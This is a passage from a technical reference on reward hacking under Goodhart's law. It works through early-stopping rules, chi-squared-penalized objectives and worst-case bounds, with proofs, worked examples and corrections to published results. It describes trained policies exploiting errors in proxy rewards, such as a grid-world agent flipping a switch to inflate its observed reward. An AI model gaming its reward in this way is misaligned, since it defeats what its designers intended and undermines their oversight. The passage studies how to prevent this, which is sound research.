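Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same 30,400 trials, 19.3% of which had shown a Goodhart drop. For each environment they drew two random rewards and took one as the true reward. They then blended the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. The discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.99, and the environments had from 2 to several hundred states.

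They did not run steepest ascent itself in these trials. One of their two training methods adds a bonus for randomness to the reward and gradually reduces the bonus. The other picks actions with probabilities that depend exponentially on how much reward each leads to under the best possible play, and gradually sharpens the preference. Both methods start close to uniformly random behaviour and end at a policy that is optimal for the proxy. The size of a drop is the highest true return during training minus the final one, on a scale where the worst achievable return is 0 and the best is 1. (The first version of the paper has this subtraction the wrong way round. The conference version corrects the main definition but not the copy in the appendix.)

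The true reward did not drop in any trial that used the stopping rule. The theorem predicts this when the angle θ is correct, and the experimenters could compute θ exactly because they had generated both rewards. The result is a good check on the mathematics and the code, but it gives no evidence about how the rule performs when someone has to guess θ.

The table gives the percentage of true reward lost when the rule stopped early, which is the more informative result. It lists the exponential method first and the randomness bonus second. It covers 30,080 trials, because numerical instability spoiled the other 320.

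| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss | A quarter of trials lost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff the agent may slip off | 43.8 / 44.5 | 42.3 / 44.4 | 71.4 / 71.8 |
| Grid with a penalty for leaving a set path | 40.5 / 41.2 | 37.2 / 36.1 | 67.9 / 70.0 |
| Grid with random rewards | 31.0 / 28.8 | 21.7 / 21.1 | 53.5 / 46.5 |
| Tree | 21.2 / 20.1 | 9.1 / 9.6 | 38.9 / 35.6 |
| Random transitions | 10.1 / 10.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 14.3 / 14.9 |

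The loss depended heavily on the environment and little on the training method. With random transitions, the typical trial lost almost nothing, but a minority of trials with large losses raised the mean loss to 10%. In the cliff worlds, the typical loss was over 40%. Every environment had some trials that lost essentially all the true reward and others where stopping early left the agent with more true reward than training to the end. Losses were smaller when θ was small.

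Even in the trials where true reward would have dropped, stopping early often gave a worse result than continuing. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those trials, relating the loss from stopping to the size of the drop. The line puts the average loss at 39% when the drop is tiny and at zero when the drop is about 21% of the full range of true return. For smaller drops, a designer would on average have done better to let training continue. The fit is loose, since the size of the drop explains only 23% of the variation.

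Further experiments on random environments varied one feature at a time. When the proxy was further from the true reward, drops were larger (a correlation of 0.29) and the true return peaked earlier in training (0.34). The discount factor had a very small effect, and the number of states had no detectable effect. The angle therefore helps predict the size of a drop, as expected from the geometry, but accounts for only 8% of the variation.

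Readers had raised the same worry in the comments on the blog post. One predicted that the rule would usually stop training too early to be useful. In this reader's example, a video game's proxy rewards moving right. Early training on this proxy also makes the character more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits would rise at first and then fall as the character learned to jump. To protect that reward too, training would have to stop before the first obstacle. Another reader replied that a limit on θ excludes rewards that are so strongly opposed to the proxy. The reply is right if the limit is tight enough, but the cliff-world results show that the worry is still partly justified.

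Another reader pointed out that the stopped policy may remain very random, since a bend occurs only when the probability of some action reaches zero. Suppose a larger version of the one-state problem has 100 actions, with proxy rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and θ = 10°. Steepest ascent from the uniform policy eliminates the actions one at a time, starting with the worst. The rule stops it with 31 actions still in use, and the best of them has a probability of only 6%. The proxy return has risen from 0.5 to 0.90, so the rule is still quite useful on average. But the theorem's guarantee covers only the average return, so a single run can still turn out badly, which matters if some of the 31 actions have serious consequences.

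### How far from the best policy?

To limit what early stopping can cost, Karwowski and colleagues offer Proposition 5. Take a proxy and a true reward that both have length one and are at a projected angle of θ. If steepest ascent on the proxy goes from π₀ to π_n, and π* is the best policy for the true reward, then according to the proposition

J(π*, R) − J(π_n, R) ≤ diameter − ‖μ_n − μ₀‖ · cos θ,

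where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two points of the polytope. The argument is short. A reward of length one can't vary by more than the diameter across the polytope, so there was at most that much to gain. Training has already gained the distance it covered times cos θ, and the difference is the most that can remain.

The second step of this argument holds on the first segment, where the path is parallel to the projected proxy and makes an angle of exactly θ with the true reward. After a bend, that angle can be much larger than θ, and the true return may even fall.

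A long, thin polytope shows how badly the bound can then fail. Suppose an agent has two actions in each of two states, A and B, and spends 99% of its time in A and 1% in B whatever it does. The polytope is a rectangle about 1.40 long and 0.014 wide. Under the proxy, the second action is better than the first by 0.049 in A and by 1.413 in B. Under the true reward, it is worse by 0.437 in A and better by 1.345 in B. If the two actions' rewards in each state are plus and minus half their difference, both reward vectors have length one and the angle θ between them is 20°.

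Suppose the starting policy chooses the second action 1% of the time in A and half the time in B. Steepest ascent first crosses the narrow width of the rectangle, until the agent always chooses the second action in B. It then follows the long side, until the agent always chooses the second action in A as well. The start and end of the path are 1.386 apart in a straight line, so the proposition implies a shortfall of at most 1.400 − 1.386 × 0.940 ≈ 0.10. But the best policy for the true reward takes the first action in A, and the trained policy falls short of it by 0.99 × 0.437 = 0.43. The subtracted term, 1.386 × 0.940 = 1.30, represents a gain in true return from training, but the true return actually fell by 0.42.

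So Proposition 5 is false for steepest ascent in general. The stopping rule would have stopped this run at the first bend, where the ratio falls to 0.035, below the threshold of 0.342. The example therefore doesn't show that the bound fails for runs that use the rule, but the published proof doesn't cover those runs after a bend either.

The bound is easy to repair by giving each segment its own factor. If segment i has length ℓᵢ and makes an angle αᵢ with the projected proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most αᵢ + θ. The shortfall is then at most

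diameter − Σ ℓᵢ cos(αᵢ + θ).

Applying the stopping rule already produces every number in the sum, and no term is negative in a run that follows the rule. Each bend reduces the amount that each further unit of distance adds to the sum, and a segment that only just passes the test adds nothing.

Even where it is valid, the bound is very loose. In the three-action example, after rescaling to the rewards' actual length, it allows a shortfall of 0.77 at the stopping point, while the real shortfall is 0.11. The diameter is also hard to compute, so Karwowski and colleagues suggest replacing it with 2/(1 − γ). This equals 200 in their scaling when γ = 0.99, and always equals 2 when occupancies are scaled to sum to one. But two lists of non-negative numbers that each sum to one are at most √2 apart. With 2 in place of the diameter, the original bound never falls below 0.59, even for a perfect proxy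 and a completed run. Using √2 is just as simple and always gives a tighter bound.

### Setting θ and measuring the path

The guarantee holds only if θ is large enough. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the true reward is outside the assumed angle, the result can be as bad as training with no rule. In the three-action example, a one-degree change in θ is enough to lose the protection. With θ anywhere from 11° to 90°, the rule stops training at the first bend. With θ set to 10°, the threshold is 0.174, so the second step passes with 0.189, and training runs to the end with the full drop in true reward. A designer who assumed an angle of 10° when it was really 21.8° would therefore get no protection.

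Overestimating θ is safe but can stop training earlier than necessary. In the four-action example, where the proxy return starts at 1.5 and has a maximum of 3, any θ above 39° stops training one bend earlier, at a proxy return of 2.33 instead of 2.67.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the method and amount of data used to learn the reward, or by having experts judge the true reward directly. In a reply under the blog post, one of them conceded that many of the numbers the method needs are hard to approximate, and agreed with a reader's objection that in familiar cases of Goodhart's law, two rewards only seem close because people have compared them over a narrow range of behaviour. The method can't detect this mistake because θ is an input.

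The designer must also measure the path, since each test uses the distance between two occupancy measures. In a small environment, the designer can calculate these measures exactly from the transition probabilities by solving a system of linear equations. In a larger one, the designer has to estimate them by running each policy many times, which Karwowski and colleagues say may be resource-intensive and noisy. Random errors in the estimates tend to make two measures look further apart than they are. This lowers the estimated gain per unit of distance, so training will often stop too soon.

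The test also needs the projected length of the proxy. The standard formula inverts a matrix with one row per state, which was already too slow for the larger environments in the experiments. The paper sketches an alternative that learns potential functions to remove all shaping from the proxy, but does not implement it. The experiments took about 100 hours in total on a 64-core machine and another 100 on an 8-core one, for problems far smaller than those people train neural networks on.

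They also say that exact steepest ascent is infeasible because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. This isn't a good reason, because although the polytope has exponentially many corners, |S| flow equations and |S||A| nonnegativity constraints describe it completely. Projecting onto it is a standard convex problem that can be solved in time polynomial in |S| and |A|. The real obstacle is that a robot or a language model has too many states to list.

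Another reader objected that reinforcement learning on language models is probably nothing like steepest ascent through occupancy measures. This objection weakens the explanation of why true reward drops in language models, but the test still applies to any two policies, however they were trained. Whether anyone could compute the test for a language model is a separate question.

The test may be more promising as a way to decide when to seek better information about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues propose training until a step fails the test, then requesting that information instead of stopping. This yields an improved proxy with a smaller θ, and training continues from the same policy. Each step is safe under the bound in force at the time, so the true return never falls, and the designer requests expert judgement only when the next step depends on it. Karwowski and colleagues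 prove that this needs only a finite number of requests if the angle shrinks towards zero. The polytope has finitely many faces, so below some angle the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart along every face.

They also claim that the procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward, but their proof has a gap. The procedure halts when it can no longer improve the return on the current proxy, and the true return may still be improvable at that point. In the thin rectangle, suppose the agent starts out always choosing the second action in A. Steepest ascent on the proxy leads to the corner where it also always chooses the second action in B. Every step passes the test at θ = 20°, yet the agent finishes 0.43 below the best true return. To close the gap in the proof, the designer would have to check before halting that the final policy is optimal for every reward still within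 θ, and ask for more information if it isn't.

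## Staying close to a reference policy

The stopping rule needs a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward over every direction in which policies can differ. Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem uses only the correlation r between the two rewards on the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits, but its guarantee gets weaker as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy.

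### The theorem

The theorem measures this movement by the chi-squared divergence. For each state-action pair, take the ratio of the trained policy's occupancy μ to the reference policy's occupancy μ_ref. The average of this ratio under the reference policy is always 1, and the divergence is its variance:

χ² = Σ μ_ref(s, a) · (μ(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a) − 1)².

If the two policies visit every pair equally often, χ² is zero. In a problem with a single choice, always taking an action that the reference policy takes with probability p gives χ² = 1/p − 1. So χ² is 1 for an action the reference policy takes half the time and 999 for one it takes once in a thousand times.

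Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues covers any proxy with a correlation of r > 0 and any policy π that visits only pairs the reference policy also visits:

(J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

The left side is the gain in true return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. The right side is the guaranteed gain. It equals the gain in proxy return, in standard deviations of the proxy, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, all divided by r.

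### The proof

The proof starts by putting both rewards on a common scale:

Z̃ = (R̃ − J(π_ref, R̃)) / σ_R̃ and Z = (R − J(π_ref, R)) / σ_R.

Under the reference policy, Z̃ and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of their product is r. Under the trained policy, their averages are the two gains in the theorem, G̃ for the proxy and G for the true reward.

Now define the residual e = Z̃ − rZ, which is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Its mean under the reference policy is 0, and its variance there is

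1 − 2r · r + r² = 1 − r².

Under the trained policy, the average of the residual is G̃ − rG. Since the average under the reference policy is zero, subtracting it changes nothing:

G̃ − rG = Σ μ · e = Σ (μ − μ_ref) · e.

Next, multiply and divide each term by √μ_ref, which turns the sum into an inner product of two lists of numbers:

Σ [√μ_ref · e] · [(μ − μ_ref) / √μ_ref].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lists' lengths. The squared length of the first list is Σ μ_ref · e², the variance of the residual, or 1 − r². The squared length of the second is Σ (μ − μ_ref)² / μ_ref, which is χ². Therefore

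G̃ − rG ≤ √((1 − r²) · χ²),

and moving the terms around and dividing by r gives the theorem.

Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when the two lists are proportional, which here means that the trained policy has shifted its time towards pairs in proportion to how much the proxy overrates them. The penalty therefore covers the worst case, in which the policy's shift exploits the proxy's errors as efficiently as possible. Liu and colleagues later proved a sharper bound, using the fact that if the proxy return has risen by a known amount, the policy's whole shift can't have gone towards exploiting errors.

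### From the bound to a training objective

The designer can't compute the true gain but can compute the guaranteed gain, given r. Multiplying it by rσ_R̃ and dropping the reference policy's proxy return, which is a constant, leaves an objective that ranks policies in the same order:

maximize J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²).

The weight λ doesn't depend on the scale of the true reward. The designer needs σ_R only to convert the guaranteed gain from standard deviations into units of true reward.

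The reference policy has χ² = 0 and a guaranteed gain of exactly zero. So a policy that maximizes the objective has a guaranteed gain of at least zero and can't have a lower true return than the reference policy. Training doesn't have to find the maximum for this to hold. Any policy with a higher penalized score than the reference policy has a positive guaranteed gain, and the designer can check this after training without ever seeing the true reward, provided that r is right and the estimate of χ² is good. (Laidlaw and colleagues estimate χ² with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.)

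If the trained policy follows some new policy with probability t and the reference policy otherwise, choosing once at the start, both the proxy gain and √χ² are t times what they would be for the new policy alone. Because the penalty uses √χ², the guaranteed gain is also t times as large. Mixing in some of the reference policy can therefore make a negative guarantee less negative, but it can never make it positive.

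### A worked example

In a simple example, a reference policy makes a single choice among three actions, picking A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.499 and C with probability 0.001. The proxy rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. The proxy equals the true reward for the two common actions but overestimates it by 8 for C, the rare one.

Under the reference policy, the proxy has a mean of 0.502 and a standard deviation of 0.506, and the true reward has a mean of 0.494 and a standard deviation of 0.529. The average product of the two rewards is 0.499 − 0.015 = 0.484, so

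r = (0.484 − 0.502 × 0.494) / (0.506 × 0.529) = 0.88.

This gives √(1 − r²) = 0.472 and λ = 0.506 × 0.472 = 0.239. The policy that always chooses B has a guaranteed gain of (0.984 − 0.472 × 1.002)/0.882 = 0.58. The table gives the same calculation for other policies.

| Policy | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain | Penalized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.502 |
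| Always A | 1 | −0.99 | −1.66 | −0.93 | −0.239 |
| Always B | 1.004 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.761 |
| B 98.9%, C 1.1% | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.774 |
| Always C | 999 | 4.94 | −11.3 | −10.4 | −4.55 |

Without a penalty, training would choose C every time and lose 10.4 standard deviations of true reward. With the penalty, C scores far below the reference policy because the reference policy rarely picks it. The objective does not include C's true reward, which is −5.

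The bound is nearly exact for C and rather pessimistic for B. The residual e is −0.17 on A, 0.14 on B and 14.1 on C. Although the reference policy picks C only once in a thousand choices, C accounts for 89% of the residual's variance, so always picking C produces nearly the largest error that a correlation of 0.88 allows. Always picking B produces very little error, but a designer who knows only r can't tell where the errors are, so the bound must also hold if they are on B.

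The mixture in the fourth row maximizes the objective, and it picks C eleven times as often as the reference policy does. Raising a very small probability slightly adds little to χ², and C has the highest proxy reward, so the guaranteed gain rises from 0.58 to 0.61. The actual gain, however, falls from 0.96 to 0.84. Maximizing the guarantee therefore doesn't necessarily maximize the true return, and it can make a harmful behaviour more common than it was under the reference policy.

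### Why dividing by r doesn't favour weak proxies

Since the theorem divides by r, a weaker correlation might seem to give a larger guaranteed gain. It doesn't, because a weaker correlation also raises the penalty, and this effect is always larger. For a fixed proxy gain G̃ and a fixed χ², the guaranteed gain changes with r at the rate

(√χ² / √(1 − r²) − G̃) / r².

Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to Z̃ instead of the residual shows that G̃ is at most √χ². For any r strictly between 0 and 1, dividing √χ² by √(1 − r²) makes it larger still, so this rate is positive whenever the policy differs from the reference policy. A higher correlation always gives a better guarantee. For the policy that always chooses B, with the proxy gain and χ² from the example, the figures would be:

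| r | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 |

Laidlaw and colleagues raise the same puzzle but word the answer backwards. They write that the lower bound decreases as a function of r, but the lemma they cite gives an upper limit on that bound, and this limit increases with r.

The designer also doesn't need to know the correlation r exactly. If r is at least 0.5, the bound calculated with r = 0.5 is valid, because the bound for the actual r is at least as high.

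### What the proof needs

**The trained policy must visit only pairs that the reference policy visits.** If it spends any time on a pair with μ_ref = 0, the χ² divergence is infinite because its ratio has a zero in the denominator. If the reference policy in the example never picked C, the two rewards would agree perfectly on A and B, with r = 1 and λ = 0. An optimizer that used the objective alone would then face no penalty and would choose C. The designer therefore has to enforce this condition separately when r is 1.

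The condition also rules out some real improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that if the only way to do better is to visit a pair that the reference policy never visits, the theorem can't certify the improvement.

The bound requires that the correlation r be positive and that the designer not overestimate it. The last step of the proof divides by r. If r is negative, this reverses the inequality and gives an upper limit on the true gain, which doesn't protect against a loss. If r is zero, the true gain drops out of the inequality.

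Overestimating r makes the penalty too small. In the example, a designer who assumed r = 0.99 would get a policy that picks C about 6% of the time, and the actual gain would fall to 0.25. With any assumed value from about 0.993 up to 1, the trained policy would pick C every time. This mistake is easy to make because a sample of the reference policy's choices that contained no C would show a correlation of exactly 1.

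The correlation and the standard deviations have to be computed under the same reference policy that χ² measures distance from. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk about the paper, Laidlaw adds that this may be the policy that produced the training data for a learned proxy. A designer might instead want to stay close to another policy that is easier to run.

Under a policy that picks A, B and C equally often, the two rewards in the example have a correlation of −0.88. A designer who used that policy as the reference but kept the old value of r = 0.88 would calculate a guaranteed gain of 0.76 for always choosing C, when the actual result would be a loss of 1.40.

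With finitely many states and actions, the reward variances are always finite. With infinitely many, they may be infinite, and then even a tiny move away from the reference policy can lower the mean true reward by an unlimited amount. Suppose that outcome n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ under the reference policy and a true reward of −2^(0.6n). The true reward then has a mean of about −3.1 but an infinite variance. A trained policy could follow the reference policy except for switching to outcome 100 with a probability of 0.1 × 2⁻⁵⁰. This gives χ² = 0.01 and lowers the mean true reward by about 102. Switching instead to outcome 200 with a probability of 0.1 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ also gives χ² = 0.01 but lowers the mean by about 105,000.

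The KL divergence penalty usually used in language-model training has a related weakness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies under this penalty reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true utility than the reference policy.

The theorem assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, because its proof writes each return as an average of rewards over the occupancy measure. In the two-state example, tossing a coin at every step gives the same occupancy measure as tossing one coin at the start to choose between always staying and always switching. The divergence between the two policies is zero, so the theorem would guarantee that replacing the single toss with repeated tosses loses no true reward. But suppose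 the true reward penalizes inconsistency by subtracting a point whenever the agent stays just after switching or switches just after staying. The agent that tosses a coin at every step then loses a point at about half of its steps, and the other agent never does.

Including the previous action in the state fixes the problem. The agent that tosses repeatedly now visits state-action pairs that the other agent never visits, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee. However, a richer state description can never lower χ² and will often raise it.

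Laidlaw and colleagues show that if both rewards depend only on the state, the same proof works with the share of time spent in each state instead of each state-action pair. Merging all the actions in a state can't raise the χ² divergence, so the guarantee is at least as strong.

### No worse than the reference policy

The guarantee is useful only if the reference policy is already acceptable, and sometimes no change to that policy has a positive guaranteed gain. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never exceeds zero. In a simple version with r = 0.5, a chatbot receives one of two prompts. The first comes up two-thirds of the time, and the reference policy gives each of two responses to it equally often. It always gives the same response to the second prompt. The three prompt-response pairs are therefore equally likely, and they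 have true rewards of 1, −1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Always giving the better response to the first prompt raises the true return by 0.82 standard deviations, but the guaranteed gain is −0.60. Every other change that the theorem covers also has a negative guaranteed gain, so the penalized objective is highest when the reference policy is left unchanged.

Here the proxy ranks the two responses correctly, and its correlation is low only because shaping makes the score for the second prompt as a whole too low. The designer can correct this by subtracting the proxy's average for each prompt, which changes the proxy's values to 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The correlation then rises to 1, and the guaranteed gain rises to 0.82, equal to the actual gain.

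For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a problem where the guaranteed gain is positive and maximizing it leads to the best policy for the true reward. They have no general condition for distinguishing such problems from unfavourable ones, and rely on experiments to show that improvement is often possible.

### How good the reference policy has to be

A positive guarantee requires that the reference policy already behaves well some of the time. Suppose the proxy's values follow a bell curve under the reference policy and r = 0.88. Choosing only from the quarter of the reference policy's behaviour that the proxy rates highest gives χ² = 3 and a guaranteed gain of 0.51. Choosing from the top tenth gives χ² = 9 and a guaranteed gain of 0.38. With the top hundredth, χ² is 99 and the guaranteed gain is −2.3, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss when optimization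 seeks behaviour this rare under the reference policy.

The condition is especially strict for a single action that the reference policy almost never takes. The guaranteed gain from always taking that action is positive only when it accounts for more than about 1 − r² of the proxy's variance. In the example with A, B and C, the threshold is 22%, and C accounts for 2.4%. A commenter under the blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* concluded that the theorem will probably be useful only where the reference policy is already capable, because the trained policy can't be exponentially more likely than the reference policy to reach any state.

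*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* similarly argues that when training with a weak reference policy, a strong penalty keeps the learned policy close to that reference, while a weaker penalty lets it exploit the proxy's errors. The paper attributes part of Laidlaw and colleagues' success to their reasonably good reference policies and argues that without such a policy, the designer has to correct the proxy itself.

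In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulator, the penalty worked but still left a large gap between the penalized policy and one trained on the true reward. The reference policy, which imitates a mix of hand-written and real government strategies, had a true reward of −12.26. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −29.57. Training with the best χ² penalty raised it to −10.68, so the method prevented reward hacking and improved on the reference policy. But training on the true reward reached −2.65, so the penalized policy achieved only 16% of that improvement over the reference policy.

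In some problems, no penalty weight separates a good policy from a reward-hacking one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) compares three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a reference policy trained in a safe version of the world, a policy trained on the true reward, and a policy that learned to hack the proxy. It tests whether any weight λ would give the policy trained on the true reward the highest penalized score.

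The weight λ has to be small enough that the good policy scores higher than the reference policy, and large enough that the good policy scores higher than the hacking policy. In the example with A, B and C, always choosing B scores higher than both the reference policy and always choosing C for any λ between 0.065 and 0.497, and the theorem's value of 0.239 is well inside that range. In the grid worlds, often no weight met both conditions. In one of them, the agent can flip a switch that changes the observed reward for moving rocks from −1 to +10, and no weight worked in any of ten training runs. In the others, the share of runs where some weight worked with the √χ² penalty ranged from none to all, depending on the world and on how the policies randomized their actions.

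These results show that a good policy can be so far from the reference policy, or a hack so rewarding on the proxy, that the penalty can't exclude the hack without also excluding the good policy. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that the penalty will select the best policy. The test is also hard on the method because it ranks only three fixed policies, and penalized training might find a fourth that improves on the reference policy while staying closer to it.

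If the reference policy is already close to the best possible, the theorem does give a guarantee about the distance from the optimum. Suppose its true return is within εσ_R of the best achievable. Corollary A.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues then limits the trained policy's shortfall from the optimum:

(max J(π*, R) − J(π, R)) / σ_R ≤ ε − guaranteed gain.

The reference policy falls short of the optimum by at most ε standard deviations, and the trained policy makes up at least the guaranteed gain, so the trained policy's shortfall is at most ε minus that gain. In the example with A, B and C, the best policy always chooses B, and the reference policy falls short of it by ε = 0.96. If the trained policy always chooses B, its guaranteed gain is 0.58, so the corollary bounds its shortfall by 0.96 − 0.58 = 0.38, although its actual shortfall is zero.

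To use the corollary, the designer has to know ε, which depends on the best achievable true return. The designer can't infer that return from a correlation measured under the reference policy, so they need some other reason to believe that the reference policy is nearly optimal. If it is, training can improve the true return only slightly.

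## The exact worst case and the most that can be guaranteed

Theorem 5.1 gives a lower limit on the gain in true reward, but usually not the highest limit that the designer's information supports. Many different true rewards fit a given proxy, reference policy and correlation r. Liu and colleagues look for the one under which a policy does worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it:

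maximize over π the minimum over R of J(π, R).

Here R ranges over all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. Changing the mean or standard deviation shifts or rescales the worst-case return but doesn't change which policy is best. The gains below are in standard deviations of true reward.

### Finding the worst reward

For each state-action pair, let the shift be ℓ = μ/μ_ref − 1. A pair that the trained policy visits twice as often as the reference policy has a shift of 1, and a pair that it never visits has a shift of −1. Under the reference policy, the shift has mean zero and variance χ². Let Z̃ and Z be the standardized proxy and true rewards from the proof of Theorem 5.1. The trained policy's gain in either reward is the covariance of that reward with the shift. Let m be the proxy gain.

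Now split the shift and the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it:

ℓ = m·Z̃ + u, where u has variance χ² − m²,

Z = r·Z̃ + √(1 − r²)·W, where W has mean 0 and variance 1.

The true gain is the covariance of these two sums. The cross terms vanish, which leaves

true gain = r·m + √(1 − r²) · Cov(u, W).

The designer knows everything in this formula except W. The covariance is lowest when W points exactly opposite to u, and it then equals −√(χ² − m²). Therefore

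worst-case gain = r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

This limit is exact because the W that attains it satisfies every condition on the true reward, so a designer who knows only r can't prove a stronger one. Liu and colleagues get the same formula with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for optimizing under constraints. The set of candidate rewards isn't convex, so they add an argument much like the one above. Fixing the mean and the correlation leaves a sphere of candidates, and on a sphere a linear function has no stationary points other than its minimum and maximum.

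Substituting the worst W gives the worst-case reward itself:

Z = r·Z̃ − √(1 − r²) · (ℓ − m·Z̃) / √(χ² − m²).

The worst-case reward is a scaled-down copy of the proxy plus a correction. The correction lowers the reward on state-action pairs that the policy visits more than their proxy reward would account for, and raises it on pairs that the policy visits less. The worst-case reward therefore depends on the policy and changes during training.

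Theorem 5.1 penalizes the whole shift, √χ², whereas the exact formula penalizes only the sideways part, √(χ² − m²), but with a larger weight. After division by r, the exact objective is m minus √(1 − r²)/r times the sideways part. At r = 0.5, the weight is 1.73, compared with 0.87 in Theorem 5.1.

For every candidate W, the opposite −W is also a candidate, so the average gain over all candidates is exactly r·m. Liu and colleagues leave for future work the idea of training a policy for good average performance over many sampled rewards. If the sample covers the candidates evenly, this amounts to training on the proxy alone and gives no protection against bad candidates.

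### The three-action example again

In the example with actions A, B and C, only two true rewards are possible, because three numbers define a reward and fixing the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation leaves only the sign of W free. One is the actual true reward, (0, 1, −5). The other is about (0.06, 0.91, 10.6), under which the proxy underrates C instead of overrating it.

| Policy | Theorem 5.1 | Exact worst case | Actual gain |
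|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −1.66 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| Always B | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| B 98.9%, C 1.1% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| B 99.4%, C 0.6% | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Always C | −11.3 | −10.4 | −10.4 |

If the policy always picks C, the actual reward is the worse of the two candidates, so the exact bound equals the actual loss. If it always picks B, the other candidate is slightly worse, so the guarantee is 0.78, below the actual 0.96.

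The two bounds are also highest for different policies. The bound in Theorem 5.1 peaks for the policy that picks C 1.1% of the time, and the exact bound peaks for the one that picks it 0.6% of the time. The second policy also earns more true reward. The exact bound is unusually close to the actual result here because there are only two candidates for the true reward. With thousands of state-action pairs, there are infinitely many candidates, and the worst may be very different from the actual reward.

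### When the guarantee turns positive

The following comparison of the bounds with each other and with the early-stopping rule was derived for this reference and is not a result from the papers.

Let φ be the angle between the shift and the proxy, so that cos φ = m/√χ². This is also the correlation between the shift and the proxy under the reference policy. Let θ now be the angle whose cosine is r. The exact worst case becomes

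√χ² · (cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ) = √χ² · cos(θ + φ).

The shift lies at an angle φ from the proxy, and the true reward lies at an angle θ from it. In the worst case they are on opposite sides of the proxy, which puts them θ + φ apart. The policy is certain to gain if θ + φ is below 90°, or equivalently if

m/√χ² > √(1 − r²).

In the same notation, Theorem 5.1's guarantee is √χ² · (cos φ − sin θ)/r, which is positive under the same condition as the exact bound. The exact bound is larger by √χ² · tan θ · (1 − sin(θ + φ)), which is never negative and is zero only at θ + φ = 90°, where both bounds are zero. The exact bound therefore guarantees larger gains, but it doesn't guarantee improvement in any case where Theorem 5.1 doesn't.

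The condition is an instance of a familiar fact about correlations. If the shift correlates with the proxy and the proxy correlates with the true reward, the shift is guaranteed to correlate with the true reward only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1.

Karwowski and colleagues use the same inequality for early stopping. They accept a step if the cosine of its angle to the proxy is at least sin θ, where θ is the projected angle. The main difference is that they use the ordinary length of the change in occupancy, √Σ(Δμ)², whereas √χ² divides each squared change by μ_ref before adding. Moving 1% of the policy's time to a given action therefore counts 22 times as much if the reference policy takes that action once in a thousand times than if it takes it half the time. This extra weight compensates for the fact that a disagreement about an action the reference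 policy rarely takes hardly lowers r. The other difference is that shaping can change r but not the projected angle.

Both differences disappear in a problem with a single state and a reference policy that picks every action equally often. The three-action problem used to explain early stopping meets both conditions, with r = cos 21.8° = 0.93. There the exact bound has the same formula as the worst-case objective in Proposition 4 of Karwowski and colleagues, if that objective measures movement from the starting policy. The bound is highest at (0.556, 0.444, 0), where the early-stopping rule also stops. Maximizing Theorem 5.1's objective moves the policy past this point to about (0.67, 0.33, 0), where the true return is 0.866 instead of 0.889.

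If training in that problem runs to the end, the exact bound still guarantees a gain of 0.46 standard deviations over the starting policy, even though the true return fell on the last step. The bound compares the trained policy only with the reference policy. But the geometry works between any two policies that keep to pairs the reference policy visits. When training moves from π_A to π_B, the true return can't fall if

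(J(π_B, R̃) − J(π_A, R̃)) / σ_R̃ ≥ √(1 − r²) · √( Σ (μ_B − μ_A)² / μ_ref ).

This gives an early-stopping rule that needs only the correlation under the reference policy, not a limit on the angle over every direction in which policies can differ. It has the usual limitation that it does not cover pairs the reference policy never visits.

As with Theorem 5.1, a designer who is unsure of r can safely underestimate it, as long as the policy has raised the proxy return. In that case φ is below 90°, so θ + φ is below 180°, and a larger θ always lowers cos(θ + φ).

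### Ceilings on the gain

Since φ can't be negative, the exact bound is at most r·√χ². By Lemma A.2 of Laidlaw and colleagues, the bound in Theorem 5.1 is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. For weak proxies this factor is about r/2, half the factor of r in the exact bound's limit.

| r | m/√χ² must exceed | Ceiling, exact bound | Ceiling, Theorem 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 · √χ² | 0.05 · √χ² |
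| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 · √χ² | 0.27 · √χ² |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.90 · √χ² | 0.63 · √χ² |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.99 · √χ² | 0.87 · √χ² |

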